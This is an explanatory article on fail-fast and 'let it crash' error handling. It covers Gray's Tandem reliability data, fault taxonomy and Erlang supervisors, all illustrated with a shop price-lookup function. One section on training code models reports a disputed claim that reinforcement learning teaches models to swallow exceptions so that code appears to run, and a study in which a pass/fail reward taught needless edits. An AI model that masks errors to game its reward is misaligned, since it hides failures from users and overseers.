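# Fail-fast and "let it crash" design as a training target for code-writing AI

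## What are a crash, a silent error and fail-fast design?

In fail-fast design, a software component that detects a fault reports it and stops, instead of carrying on with a result that may be wrong. The term dates from 1985, when Jim Gray, an engineer at the computer maker Tandem, wrote that a module should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating" (quoted in *Background on “fail fast”*). Programmers in the language Erlang follow a related practice, "let it crash", in which a separate process, the supervisor, restarts whatever stopped. Much software follows neither practice. In *Fail Fast*, Shore complains that many people instead recommend software that automatically works around its errors, and that such software later fails in mysterious ways.

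The same choice arises for language models that write code. Developers train these models partly by running the programs the models write and scoring the results, and the scoring may favour one way of handling errors over another.

### One price lookup, three versions

An online shop keeps its prices in a database table named `products`. The Python function below takes a product's number and returns its price.

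```python
def price(product_id):
    cursor = connect().cursor()
    cursor.execute("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", (product_id,))
    return cursor.fetchone()[0]
```

The function connects to the database, sends it a query, fetches the first matching row and returns its first value. It contains no error handling, so any exception (an error signal that interrupts normal execution) goes straight to its caller. According to *Errors and Exceptions* in the Python documentation, when an exception occurs inside a `try` block, Python runs the `except` clause that names its type. If no clause matches, the exception passes to outer `try` blocks, including those in calling functions. If nothing handles it, execution stops with an error message.

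That last outcome is a crash, in which a program or process stops because of an error that nothing in it handled. Whether an exception becomes a crash therefore depends on the callers. If the shop's checkout page calls `price` and handles exceptions by telling the customer that the price is unavailable, the exception ends one request and the program keeps running. If a nightly script that prints price labels calls `price` with no handler, the same exception crashes the script.

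A programmer who wants neither outcome might wrap the plain function in another:

```python
def price_or_zero(product_id):
    try:
        return price(product_id)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

`Exception` works here as a wildcard that matches almost every type, so whatever goes wrong, the caller gets 0. A more selective wrapper catches only the type of exception that a timeout or a lost connection raises, tries again, and gives the exception back to the caller if the third attempt also fails:

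```python
def price_with_retry(product_id):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return price(product_id)
        except OperationalError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(1)
```

The name `OperationalError` comes from *Python Database API Specification v2.0* (Lemburg, 2001), the standard for Python's database modules. This exception covers problems in the database's operation that the programmer does not necessarily control, such as an unexpected disconnect.

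If the table's name is misspelled as `product` in the query, the database cannot find the table. Lemburg's standard puts this error in a different class, `ProgrammingError`, as does the documentation of MySQL's Python connector. The plain `price` raises that exception the first time it runs, with a message that, under the standard, should give the caller a fairly good idea of what went wrong. `price_with_retry` also raises it without any delay, because its handler does not match `ProgrammingError`. `price_or_zero` returns 0 for every product. Because 0 is a valid number, the checkout adds it to the total as usual, and the shop charges nothing for its goods until somebody checks the takings.

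If the table name is corrected but the network drops for one second, the plain function raises an `OperationalError`. One customer sees an apology and can reload the page, while the label script crashes, although a second run would succeed. `price_with_retry` waits a second, retries and returns the correct price. `price_or_zero` returns zero, so anyone who checks out during that second is charged nothing. It returns correct prices afterwards, which makes the fault very hard to reproduce.

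There is a case for the plain version even in this second trace, where the retrying version seems to do better. *Fail Fast, Fail Often*, a university blog post, argues that a function that copies a file between machines shouldn't retry for an hour before giving up, because the application calling it has far more information about what tolerance it needs. The application may have another file server to try at once, or it may be a batch job that will run for weeks. Retries also multiply. If three layers of a program each make three attempts, a lasting outage leads to 27 queries at the bottom layer, and the user waits through all of them.

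### Silent errors, masking and defensive programming

`price_or_zero` produces a silent error, which means the program continues and gives a wrong or degraded result with no sign that anything failed. It does this by masking, the practice of catching or avoiding an error and continuing as if it had not happened, here by returning a default value. The `except Exception` line is a broad catch, an error handler that catches every kind of exception, including ones the author did not foresee.

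Broad catches and masking often occur together, but neither requires the other. The Python documentation includes a broad catch that prints the exception and then raises it again, so the error isn't hidden, though its general advice is to catch specific types and let unexpected ones propagate. Masking can also happen without an exception. In Shore's example, a function reads a setting from a configuration file and returns a default of 10 when the setting is missing, whereas the fail-fast version would throw an exception. Logging a warning before returning the default helps a little, since an operator may read the log, but the calling code still can't distinguish the default from a configured value.

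Defensive programming is the wider term for adding checks, error handlers and fallbacks for things that might go wrong. It includes both `price_with_retry` and `price_or_zero`. Some defensive checks are fail-fast in spirit, because they are meant to stop the program sooner. For example, Triton DataCenter's *Error Handling in Node.js*, a guide for people who write server programs in JavaScript, recommends that a function check the types of all its arguments at the start and throw an error immediately if one is wrong. In judging whether code is "too defensive", the number of checks therefore matters less than what happens when one fails.

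### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study reliability use "error" more narrowly than most people do when they talk about bugs, where it can mean almost anything that goes wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

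In the shop, the misspelt table name is a fault. It lies dormant until somebody asks for a price. Running the query then activates the fault and puts the function in an erroneous state. If the function returns 0, it has failed. A component's failure acts as an external fault on the component that uses it, so the 0 introduces a new error into the checkout's total, and the shop as a whole fails when it charges the customer too little. Many errors never make the whole system fail. For example, a wrong price harms no one if nobody buys the product.

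The taxonomy also classifies failures by whether the system signals them. In its terms, a silent error is an unsignalled failure in which the content of the output is wrong. (The paper uses "silent failure" for a component that delivers no output at all.) A fail-stop system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. Fail-fast design aims at something close to this by breaking the chain at the first component that detects the error, before a wrong value can reach the next one. The benefit depends on the detecting mechanism, which, as Avižienis and colleagues note, can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. If a false alarm stops the checkout over a harmless oddity, the shop loses a sale.

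### Timeouts, missing records and bugs

How a program should respond to an error depends on the kind of error. Triton DataCenter's guide distinguishes operational errors from programmer errors. Operational errors are run-time problems that even correctly written programs encounter, such as a request timing out, a remote server refusing the connection or the machine running out of memory. Every correct program has to deal with them, and the possible responses include retrying, reconnecting and passing the failure to the caller. The one-second network drop is an operational error, and `price_with_retry` is one such response to it. If no level of the program handles an operational error, that is itself a bug, according to the guide.

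Programmer errors are bugs, such as a mistyped name or an argument of the wrong type. The guide argues that no handler can deal with them properly, because a programmer who knew what to put in the handler would have written that code in place of the broken code. Retrying does not help, since a misspelt query, for example, will fail on every attempt. The guide recommends crashing immediately and having another program do the restart, because nobody anticipated the bug and so nobody can be sure what state it has left the program in. In one of the guide's examples, a database connection stays logged in as one user and then serves another user's request.

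A missing record fits neither description well. Suppose a customer follows an old link to product 904, which the shop has deleted. The network is fine and the query is correct, but there is no price to return. Under Lemburg's standard, `fetchone()` signals this by returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The plain function then tries to take the first item of `None`, and Python raises a `TypeError`. The function does stop, but only by luck, and the error message mentions types rather than a missing product. `price_or_zero` returns 0 again. The author could add two lines that check for `None` and raise an exception naming the product, or could document that the function returns `None` for unknown products and require callers to check. Either is defensible, and the choice belongs in the function's specification. Returning 0 is a poor choice under any specification, because a free sample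 also costs 0.

The guide classifies invalid user input as an operational error, so it would probably classify the deleted product as one too. It is still useful to treat a missing record like this one separately, because a retry can fix a timeout but not a missing record. The right output for a missing record is often the exception itself, which a test can check for directly.

The exception's type is good evidence of which situation has occurred, but not proof. `OperationalError` also covers a data source name that the module cannot find, which may be due to a typo in a configuration file. `price_with_retry` would try three times before reporting that bug. A missing record may come from a bug elsewhere that passed the wrong product number. The same event can also be a bug on one machine and an operational error on another. When a server crashes on a mistyped variable, its clients see a dropped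 connection, which is an ordinary operational error for them.

### How developers train a code-writing model

Training a code-writing model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of existing documents and code. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one such pipeline. The team used code from the sharing site GitHub in 370 programming languages, including roughly 600 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of whole repositories. The model can pick up any error-handling habit common among human programmers from this material. The team then fine-tuned the model on selected example answers. A software agent posing as a user ran the code in candidate answers, and the team filtered out what did not work. A separate model compared answers in pairs for accuracy, usefulness and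 style. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a model at this stage is still imitating the examples in its data.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, each program gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes programs with higher rewards more likely. The reward most often comes from unit tests, short checks that call the code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. A test for the price lookup might put a product costing 25 dollars in a trial database and check that the function returns 25. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach to the later training of code models. In the form it studies, the reward is 1 if the program passes its test suite and 0 otherwise. The Qwen team had models write the tests as well, and kept those on which independently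 generated solutions most agreed. Rewards can also come from people's ratings or from a reward model, such as the one *CodeScaler* (2026) trains to score code without running it.

Critics say this training punishes crashes more than silent errors when it should do the opposite, a claim that remains in dispute. In its best-known version, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote in a post that reinforcement learning leaves models "mortally terrified of exceptions" and asked for better rewards where exceptions occur. His post is a complaint from experience and contains no measurements. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, proposes the hypothesis that human raters often reward a script for running to completion in a simple sandbox (an isolated environment for trying out code), so a program that swallows an exception can score better than one that reports it. For example,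 a rater who tried the price lookup in a sandbox with no database would see `price_or_zero` print a number and the plain version print an error message.

There is some evidence that a pass-or-fail reward can teach unintended habits. Zhan and colleagues trained a small model to repair faulty programs, rewarding it only for passing unit tests, and periodically gave it 200 programs that had no bugs. The model left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start of training but only 20.5% by the end, so it had learned to make more needless edits, although training had never included a correct program. The experiment did not examine how the model handled exceptions.

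## Why did Jim Gray want faulty software to stop?

Jim Gray was an engineer at Tandem, which sold computers for work that cannot tolerate long outages, such as patient monitoring and online transaction processing. Yet he argued that faulty software should stop, based on an analogy with hardware and on records of what had interrupted service for Tandem's customers. According to All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading*, his report was for a very long time the only available study of reliability in production computer systems.

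### What interrupted service

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed the failures that customers reported over seven months on more than 2,000 systems, with over 1,300 years of combined running time. Customers reported 166 failures, or one per system every 7.8 years. Gray estimated from interviews that about half of all failures went unreported, which would cut the interval to about four years. Conventional systems of the time failed every week or two.

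About a third of the failures came from new products that still had early bugs. Gray excluded those and the failures of discs that had no duplicate, then sorted the remaining 107 by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between such failures |
|---|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance, operation, configuration) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
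| Environment (mostly power cuts) | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | |

These percentages are uncertain because Tandem heard about some kinds of failure more often than others. Customers reported almost every failure that Tandem had caused. But operators who brought a system down were less likely to tell the manufacturer, and Gray guessed that only 30% of the faults in customers' own programs were reported. Correcting for that would raise software's share to about 30%. Power cuts were under-reported too, since the machines could withstand four hours without electricity. Hardware's true share was therefore probably lower than 18%. Five years later, *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) found that software accounted for 62% of reported outages and operations for 15%, while hardware and its maintenance had become much more reliable.

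Gray calculated that the 1985 sample contained about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. The machines achieved this with only two copies of each part. John von Neumann, who first analysed mathematically how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, had needed 20,000-fold redundancy to get a century between failures. In his model a fault in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine, whereas a Tandem system consisted of separate modules, each of which either worked properly or stopped. If a broken module could keep running and give wrong answers, nobody could tell which of the two copies was right. If it always stops, any answer that arrives is correct. Gray wanted to build software in the same way.

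### Reliability, availability and quick recovery

Gray defines reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing within the specified response time. When the shop's `price` function raises an exception, it is unavailable for that request but still reliable. In the same situation, `price_or_zero` is neither, because it returns the wrong price, although a monitor that only checks whether the shop replies would show it as working.

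Gray expresses availability as the fraction of time for which a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

In Gray's example, a well-managed conventional system has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of two weeks (336 hours) and a mean time to repair (MTTR) of 90 minutes, so its availability is 336 / 337.5, or 99.6%. Very little of the 90 minutes goes to the original problem. The operator decides on a restart after three minutes and the database is running again after 17, but the terminal network isn't back until minute 70, and users need another 20 minutes to resume their work.

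Now suppose that a process fails every day, 14 times as often, but a spare takes over within ten seconds. Its availability is 86,400 / 86,410, or 99.99%. Over two weeks, users lose 140 seconds instead of 90 minutes. If recovery is fast enough, frequent stops cause little downtime, so it is reasonable to stop a process on the mere suspicion of a fault.

We can use the same formula to estimate how much a silent error reduces availability, if we count repair time from when the results go wrong. If `price_or_zero` starts returning 0 and the staff find out from the next day's takings, the repair takes at least 24 hours. Even if this happens only once per two weeks (336 hours) of correct service, availability falls to 336 / 360, or 93%. The formula understates the harm because the shop gives away goods during those 24 hours, which it wouldn't do if it were closed.

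### How the remedy works

Gray's design divides software into running programs, called processes, that share no memory and communicate only through messages. A faulty process cannot directly overwrite another's data, so stopping it contains most of the damage.

In Gray's design, each process routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. If a check fails, the process signals a failure and stops. Gray calls this defensive programming, though he means only checks that stop the process when they fail. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay*, Lindsay, who designed database systems at IBM, mentions spending perhaps 10 percent of the lines of code on such checks. His rule for systems that store lasting data is "don't blunder forward if you're not sure what you're doing".

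Something else then has to detect that the process has stopped. The process may report its own failure, or it may send an "I am alive" message at regular intervals, so that a missing message reveals the failure. A backup process on another processor then takes over. Gray calls the two processes a process pair. Erlang's supervisors do a similar job to the backup.

It is hard to decide how much of the first process's state the backup should keep. In a lockstep pair, both processes execute the same instructions at the same time. This protects against a broken processor but not against a bug, because both processes hit the bug together. In a checkpointing pair, the first process sends its state to the backup before each major event, which works very well but is difficult to program. Gray preferred the simplest kind, in which the backup starts with no record of what the first process was doing.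 On its own, this design would leave the backup with half-finished changes in the database.

Transactions solve that problem. A transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. Suppose the shop's order process lowers the stock count for a lamp and then stops before it records the sale. The backup has no record of the order, but the database logged the stock change as part of an unfinished transaction, so the database restores the old count. The system then runs the order again from the original message. The customer notices a short delay, and the shop records one sale.

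When the underlying system handles recovery, the code that detects an error doesn't need a plan for repairing it. An application programmer can write ordinary fail-fast modules in Cobol or Fortran and abort the transaction when things get too complicated. Programmers who write the operating system's kernel, some device drivers and the transaction mechanism itself must still program the more difficult kinds of process pair.

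### Fail-stop processors

For the idea of a module that works properly or stops, Gray cites *Fail-Stop Processors*, a 1983 paper by Richard Schlichting and Fred Schneider. A year after that paper, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defined a fail-stop processor by three properties:

- It halts instead of making an erroneous change of state that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
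- Part of its storage survives every failure, and any other processor can read it.

Halting alone would satisfy only the first property and leave the work unfinished. Gray's "I am alive" messages serve the second, and the transaction log serves the third. An application that needs N such processors can keep running through f failures if it has N + f of them.

No real processor fully meets this definition. Schneider points out that with finite hardware, a finite number of failures could disable all the error detection. His paper therefore constructs an approximation that behaves correctly unless more than k of its components fail. It uses k + 1 processors to run copies of the same program and 2k + 1 to hold copies of the stored data. Tolerating one failure therefore requires two processors to run the program and three to store the data. The storage accepts a change only if both copies of the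 program request it, and a disagreement halts them.

Comparing copies catches a broken processor but misses a bug that both copies share. Two working processors running `price_or_zero` would both return a price of zero for the lamp, so the comparison would find no error. Someone therefore has to write checks that the software's results make sense.

### Heisenbugs and Bohrbugs

The backup in a process pair runs the same code as the process that stopped, so one might expect it to fail in the same way. Gray conjectured that it usually would not, because most faults in production software are transient. If the program starts afresh and retries the operation, the operation will usually succeed. He called such faults Heisenbugs, as against Bohrbugs, which are solid and fail on every attempt. (Lindsay, who says he was present when the word was coined, defines a Heisenbug slightly differently, as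 one that disappears when a programmer tries to observe it.)

Gray reasoned that reviews, testing and months or years of use remove the bugs that cause a failure every time, since those are easy to find. The remaining bugs appear only under rare conditions, such as a full disk, a lost interrupt or two processes touching the same data at an unlucky moment. Those conditions have changed a little by the time of the retry.

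Gray supported this with a count from the error logs of the spooler, a program built from fail-fast processes, on several dozen systems. Whenever one process stopped, its partner retried the operation, and if the partner failed too, Gray classed the fault as a Bohrbug. Only one of 132 faults was a Bohrbug, though all of them came from a single mature program. Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system, whose recovery routines kept the system going in 76% of the cases they handled.

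Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, tested the idea more thoroughly by studying reports from 1991 about Tandem's operating system, which halts its processor when it detects an error it cannot recover from. In 138 of 169 software failures (82%), only one processor halted, and a backup on another processor usually took over in about ten seconds. One of these failures began when a busy processor ran out of buffers, areas of memory for data in transit. A faulty routine reported success anyway, and the process that had requested the buffer used an invalid address, which halted the processor. The backup probably succeeded because its own processor had a free buffer.

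Yet only 40 of the 138 cases fitted Gray's explanation, in which the backup repeats the failed task without triggering the fault. In 28 others the backup never had to repeat the task, often because it was a command that an operator could enter again later. In 22 the process that failed was itself a backup, so some of the bugs that the pairs survived came from using pairs. Without these last two groups the success rate falls to 74%.

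The backup halted on the same fault in 17 cases, compared with the 40 in which a retry succeeded. By this rough comparison, retries worked about 70% of the time, far less often than in Gray's spooler logs. The true rate may be higher, because Tandem's engineers believed that about 80% of software failures went unreported and that most of those halted only one processor. Gray's conjecture holds up fairly well for Tandem's software, but his ratio of 131 to 1 does not seem to generalise.

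When a fault is repeatable, the backup that takes over receives the same request and stops too. At Tandem, this could cut other processors off from a set of discs they needed, and they then halted as well. About half of the multiple halts ended with a reload of the entire system. Lee and Iyer doubt that a third copy would help, because it might well halt on the same fault. If a table name in the query were misspelt, the shop would charge nobody a wrong price but would stay closed until somebody fixed the query.

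Gray's argument applies less well to new code, which has not been through the years of testing and use that remove Bohrbugs. Restarting a new program will probably save fewer requests than restarting did at Tandem, and the error report will matter more.

### Finding the bug

Shore's "Fail Fast", a 2004 column in *IEEE Software*, argues that software ends up more robust and has fewer defects when it fails immediately and visibly. A mistake is easier to find when its first symptom appears close to it. The plain `price` reports a misspelt query at the line that ran it. With `price_or_zero`, the first symptom may be a low total in the accounts, and a programmer then has to check discounts, refunds and the payment system before reaching the query.

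Lee and Iyer describe an example in which one process sent another a byte too many. Usually the buffer had room, but when a message filled it exactly, the extra byte overwrote a tag that marked the buffer's end. To save time, the system did not check the tags after every transfer. The processor halted only later, when a different piece of code, the buffer manager, found the damage after the process returned the buffer. In 26 of the 179 reports Lee and Iyer analysed, Tandem's staff believed software was to blame but had not yet found the fault. Lee and Iyer suspect that late detection played a part in many of these.

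Late detection had one accidental benefit. The transfer had already finished when the processor halted, so the backup did not repeat it and did not hit the bug. Lee and Iyer warn against treating this as good design, because late detection makes recovery and diagnosis harder.

Stopping at the first error can also waste time. In *Fail Fast and User Interaction* (2005), Shore published a letter from a reader, Dave Kipfer, about a configuration file with several settings missing. If the program stops at the first missing setting, the user adds it, restarts and finds the next one. Kipfer asked for some middle ground. One answer is to check the whole file at startup, list everything missing and then stop, which is still fail-fast because the program never runs with a guessed value.

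### Components that slow down instead of stopping

Gray's remedy depends on other components being able to recognise a failure. In *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!* (2021), Pat Helland argues that cloud computing undermines this condition. He describes "gray failures", in which a server or part of a network slows down, sometimes to less than 1% of its normal speed. The slow server still answers the health check, so the system keeps sending it work, and the work piles up. Helland considers this far worse than a server that stops.

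Health checks have always involved guessing whether a server has failed. A supervising server sends it a message, tries again if there is no reply, and eventually declares it dead. In a company's own data centre, with predictable machines and spare network capacity, the guess was nearly always right. In the cloud, a virtual machine competes with others on the same hardware, and network congestion may delay its messages. A short timeout will then remove healthy servers, while a long one will leave faulty servers in place. Schneider had already warned in 1984 that processors relying on timeouts might disagree about whether another processor had halted, with potentially disastrous results if it was still running. Helland's example is the Hadoop file system, which may become corrupted if two servers both act as its primary directory.

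Helland's proposals let a system keep working without deciding whether a particular server is dead. When any of several copies can answer a request and a slightly old answer will do, as with a product catalogue, the client can stop waiting for one copy and ask another. To save data, a system can write to several storage servers and continue once enough of them have confirmed. Amazon's Aurora database works this way, so one slow server does not hold it up.

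These methods do not suit every system. Retrying on another server is easy when the answer can be slightly out of date, but much harder when a database must give every user the latest value. In *Decoupled Transactions*, Helland (2022) offers a thought experiment about a database that would make progress without waiting for up to F slow servers.

Helland's criticism is about how one machine detects trouble in another, so it doesn't weaken the case against `price_or_zero`, which discards an exception it has already received. But it does reveal a problem with the plain `price`. If the database takes ten minutes to answer, no exception occurs and `price` keeps waiting. Gray's definition of availability includes response time, so the shop is unavailable during the wait. To make `price` fail fast here, the programmer has to set a time limit, which means guessing, as with a health check, how long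 to wait before treating a slow machine as failed.

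## How does Erlang recover from crashes?

Erlang began in 1986 at the telephone-equipment maker Ericsson, as an experiment in programming telephone exchanges. An exchange handles tens of thousands of activities at once and has to run for years without stopping. Erlang's designers assumed that programs of that size would always contain bugs. *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003) describes the method that Armstrong and his colleagues built on that assumption.

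Like Gray's process pairs, Erlang relies on retries, but it assigns recovery to a supervisor that does none of the failed process's work. For bugs that recur, Armstrong advises abandoning the task and attempting a simpler one.

### Isolated processes

An Erlang process is a running piece of a program with its own memory. Erlang's runtime system manages these processes instead of using the operating system's, which need far more resources. According to Ericsson's Erlang efficiency guide, *Processes*, a new process takes up about 2.6 kilobytes, and a system can have hundreds of thousands of them or even millions. A programmer can therefore give every phone call or customer its own process. If processes needed far more memory, many customers would have to share one, and a crash would interrupt them all.

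As in Gray's design, processes exchange data only by sending messages, which the runtime system copies from the sender's memory to the receiver's. Suppose one process in the online shop looks up prices and another runs the checkout. The checkout requests the price of a lamp and receives its own copy of the answer. If the lookup process then crashes halfway through updating its price list, the half-updated list disappears with it and the checkout's copy stays intact. In most other languages, the parts of a program that run at the same time are threads, which share memory. After a thread crashes, nobody can be sure what it has done to data that other threads are still using.

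For efficiency, the runtime system does not copy constants or large blocks of binary data between processes on the same machine. This is safe because no process can change them in place.

Isolation protects data better than it protects resources. Armstrong concedes that a process can harm the others by using too much of the processor or memory they all share. The Erlang Solutions slides *Hitchhikers Tour of the BEAM* (2013) warn that the shared area for large binary data can grow until the whole system crashes. Isolation also doesn't catch wrong answers. If the lookup process mistakenly sends a price of 0, the checkout still receives a valid message, but with the wrong price.

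### Links and monitors

When a process crashes, other processes have to be notified. Erlang has two mechanisms for this, both described in the *Processes* chapter of Ericsson's reference manual.

A link connects two processes in both directions. When either terminates, the runtime system sends the other an exit signal containing the reason. Unless the reason is `normal`, the receiver terminates too, and the signal spreads through its own links. A group of linked processes that cannot work without each other therefore stops together, and none waits forever for a reply. A process can instead "trap exits", as supervisors do, so that it receives the signal as an ordinary message and keeps running.

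A monitor works in one direction only. The monitoring process receives a message when the other process terminates, but keeps running. If the monitoring process crashes, the other is unaffected. In the shop, the checkout can monitor the lookup process while it waits for a price. If the lookup process crashes on a misspelt query, the checkout receives the reason for the crash instead of a price, and can tell the customer that the price is unavailable.

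Both mechanisms also work between computers. If a machine stops, the runtime system on a surviving machine generates the exit signal, so programmers can write the same kind of recovery code for software and hardware failures. But when the network connection between two machines drops, each side receives the reason `noconnection`, even though the process on the other side may still be running. Erlang does not solve the problem Helland described, that there is no certain way to detect from one machine whether another has failed.

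### A supervision tree, step by step

Erlang comes with a set of libraries called OTP, which includes a ready-made supervisor. The programmer gives it a list of child processes and a few settings. Each child is either a worker, which does part of the program's actual job, or another supervisor, so the whole program forms a tree. The shop might run this one:

```
shop supervisor      (one_for_one, 1 restart in 60 seconds)
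├── price supervisor (rest_for_one, 3 restarts in 30 seconds)
│   ├── connection
│   ├── lookup
│   └── totals
└── mailer
```

The `connection` process holds the connection to the database, `lookup` uses it to find prices, and `totals` gets prices from `lookup` and adds up orders. The `mailer` process sends receipts.

Suppose `lookup` crashes. The runtime system first releases the names and data tables that the process held, then sends an exit signal to the price supervisor, which is linked to all its children. The supervisor checks whether this child should restart. As Ericsson's *Supervisor Behaviour* explains, a `permanent` child always restarts, a `transient` one restarts only if it ended abnormally, and a `temporary` one never does. All the children here are permanent, so the supervisor adds this restart to its count of recent ones. If the count is within the limit, the supervisor applies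 its restart strategy.

| Strategy | What restarts when `lookup` crashes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| `one_for_one` | `lookup` | The children are independent |
| `one_for_all` | `connection`, `lookup` and `totals` | Each child needs all the others |
| `rest_for_one` | `lookup` and `totals` | Later children depend on earlier ones |

The order of the list matters for `rest_for_one` because the supervisor starts its children in that order. Here it stops `totals`, which may still be waiting for an answer from the old `lookup`, then restarts `lookup` and `totals` and leaves the database connection open.

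The restart limit deals with faults that a restart doesn't fix. Suppose someone installs a version of `lookup` with a misspelt table name, so it crashes on every request, and a request arrives every two seconds.

| Seconds since first crash | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | `lookup` crashes three times, and the price supervisor restarts it and `totals` each time. |
| 6 | A fourth restart within 30 seconds would exceed the limit, so the price supervisor stops its children and then itself. The shop supervisor starts a new price supervisor, which starts all three children. |
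| 8, 10, 12 | The new price supervisor, whose count began at zero, makes three more restarts. |
| 14 | The price supervisor stops itself again. A second restart within 60 seconds would exceed the shop supervisor's limit of one, so it stops `mailer` and then itself. |

The shop shuts down fourteen seconds after the first crash. Supervisors pass a failure upwards because a larger restart may clear a problem that a smaller one left alone. If a damaged database connection had been causing the crashes, the restart at six seconds would have stopped them, because it was the first to restart `connection`. Restarting can't fix a misspelt query, and in this case the escalation also stopped `mailer`, which had been working properly.

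Restart limits at different levels roughly multiply, so if two levels each allow ten restarts, a broken child restarts about 100 times before the program stops. Ericsson suggests a limit of about three for the top supervisor in such a case. A supervisor reacts only to how often its children crash. If the shop received one request every 20 seconds, `lookup` would never crash more than twice in 30 seconds, so it would keep crashing and restarting until somebody read the log. Customers would see error messages the whole time, but none would receive free goods.

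### What a worker still has to handle

Two of Armstrong's slogans, "let it crash" and "do not program defensively", apply to errors, which he defines narrowly. The runtime system raises an exception when it cannot carry out an instruction, but the exception is an error only if the programmer doesn't know what to do about it. If the programmer has decided what should happen when a program tries to open a missing file, the code catches the exception and carries on.

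In *Programming Distributed Systems*, Bieniusa and Schimpf (2020), who teach Erlang at university, say that code should handle predictable errors itself, often by returning a special value, and leave unpredictable ones to supervisors. This nearly matches Triton DataCenter's division between operational and programmer errors, except that Bieniusa and Schimpf count exhausted resources as unpredictable.

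When the specification does not cover a case, Armstrong wants the code to raise an exception. His example is a function that translates instructions into numbers for a microprocessor:

```erlang
asm(load)  -> 1;
asm(store) -> 2.
```

If another part of the program calls `asm(jump)`, neither line matches and Erlang raises an exception that identifies the function and the argument. A defensive programmer might add a third line that returns a default number, but that number would be a guess. Armstrong complains that many programmers treat gaps in a specification as an opportunity for "creative guess-work". The 0 in `price_or_zero` is such a guess. Adding a line that raises an exception explicitly would make the function longer, and its message would often be no better than the automatic one.

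The same principle applies to missing records. Armstrong recommends that a dictionary library offer two lookup functions: `fetch`, which raises an exception if the entry is missing, and `search`, which returns `not_found`. The caller's choice shows whether a missing entry would be a bug. The shop should use `search` when a customer follows an old link to the deleted product 904. `fetch` is better when the shop prints labels from a list of products it has just loaded, since a missing product then means something has gone wrong.

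Input from outside still needs checking. Under the programming rules reproduced in Armstrong's thesis, a small part of the code should check data when it first enters the system, and the remaining functions should assume it is correct. The shop's web page would check that a product number typed by a customer is a number, and `lookup` would not check again. Gray, by contrast, wanted such checks in every process. Armstrong can ask for fewer handwritten checks partly because Erlang already compares arguments with the patterns in each function.

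Those automatic checks catch only values that fit no pattern, and a price of 0 fits the pattern for a number. In the slides for a later talk, KTH's *How to write fault-tolerant software*, Armstrong calls such errors "silent and deadly" and asks how anyone can recognise a wrong value without a specification. Letting processes crash does not help with these errors because they don't cause a crash, so the thesis also recommends turning requirements into assertions, which raise an exception if a stated condition is false. The shop could assert that every price is above zero, or that every lookup finishes within two seconds.

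### The error kernel

A designer who lets most of a program crash has to decide which part must not crash. Armstrong calls this part the error kernel and says that identifying it should be the first step in system design. An operating system's kernel has to be correct, for example, whereas a bug in a word processor affects only the people using it. In an Erlang system, the error kernel often includes an in-memory database that records the state of the hardware.

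Supervisors have to be correct too, since a broken supervisor cannot repair anything. OTP makes this easier because the difficult code is in the library and the programmer supplies only settings. More generally, Armstrong advises having experts write a few difficult modules and less experienced programmers write the many easy ones.

Important data can end up outside the error kernel by accident. Vinoski (2011), in *Let It Crash... Except When You Shouldn't*, describes a system that delivered video over the web and tracked each paying subscriber's usage. One process owned the in-memory table that held this data. During a debugging session, someone repeatedly looked up a subscriber, and a lookup failed after the subscriber logged out. The process had no code to handle a failed lookup, so it crashed. Erlang deletes such a table when its owner terminates, so the company lost all the usage data.

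Vinoski's remedy is to add a very simple manager process to look after the table. The manager creates the table, names itself as heir and gives the table to the worker. If the worker crashes, the table returns to the manager, which can hand it to the replacement. The manager does so little that it is extremely unlikely to fail. The remedy depends on the data being sound, because if a bad entry in the table caused the crash, the new worker will inherit it.

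### Evidence from the AXD301 switch

Most of the evidence in Armstrong's thesis comes from the AXD301, a switch for high-speed telecommunications networks that Ericsson first delivered in 1998. In December 2001 its software contained 1,136,150 lines of Erlang in 2,248 modules, and by 2003 the total had passed 1.7 million lines. More than 40 programmers worked on the code over four years, so the method suits large teams and large products. There is much less evidence that it makes those products reliable.

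Armstrong searched Ericsson's trouble reports for signs that the switch had recovered from software errors, and he describes two cases. In 2003, a process that collected performance measurements called a function with hundreds of lines of cases, none of which covered the request. The process crashed and the measurement failed, but calls were unaffected. Armstrong found the missing case from the error log alone, without knowing what the function was for. The second case was a 2002 test in which one processor took over from another. The software logged several errors, but traffic continued normally.

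Two selected examples show that recovery happened, but not how often it failed. Ericsson planned no routine fix for either fault in the release where it appeared, because neither disturbed traffic. Good recovery may therefore leave faults that do little harm in the product for a long time.

Ulf Wiger, the AXD301's chief software architect, found that restarting a failed process with the same arguments often worked. When it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't help either, so the AXD301's supervision trees were broad and shallow. His experience supports Gray's idea that many faults are transient, but it casts doubt on the value of escalation, at least for this product. In the shop's tree, it suggests that the restarts in the first four seconds would be more useful than the larger one at six. Armstrong gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

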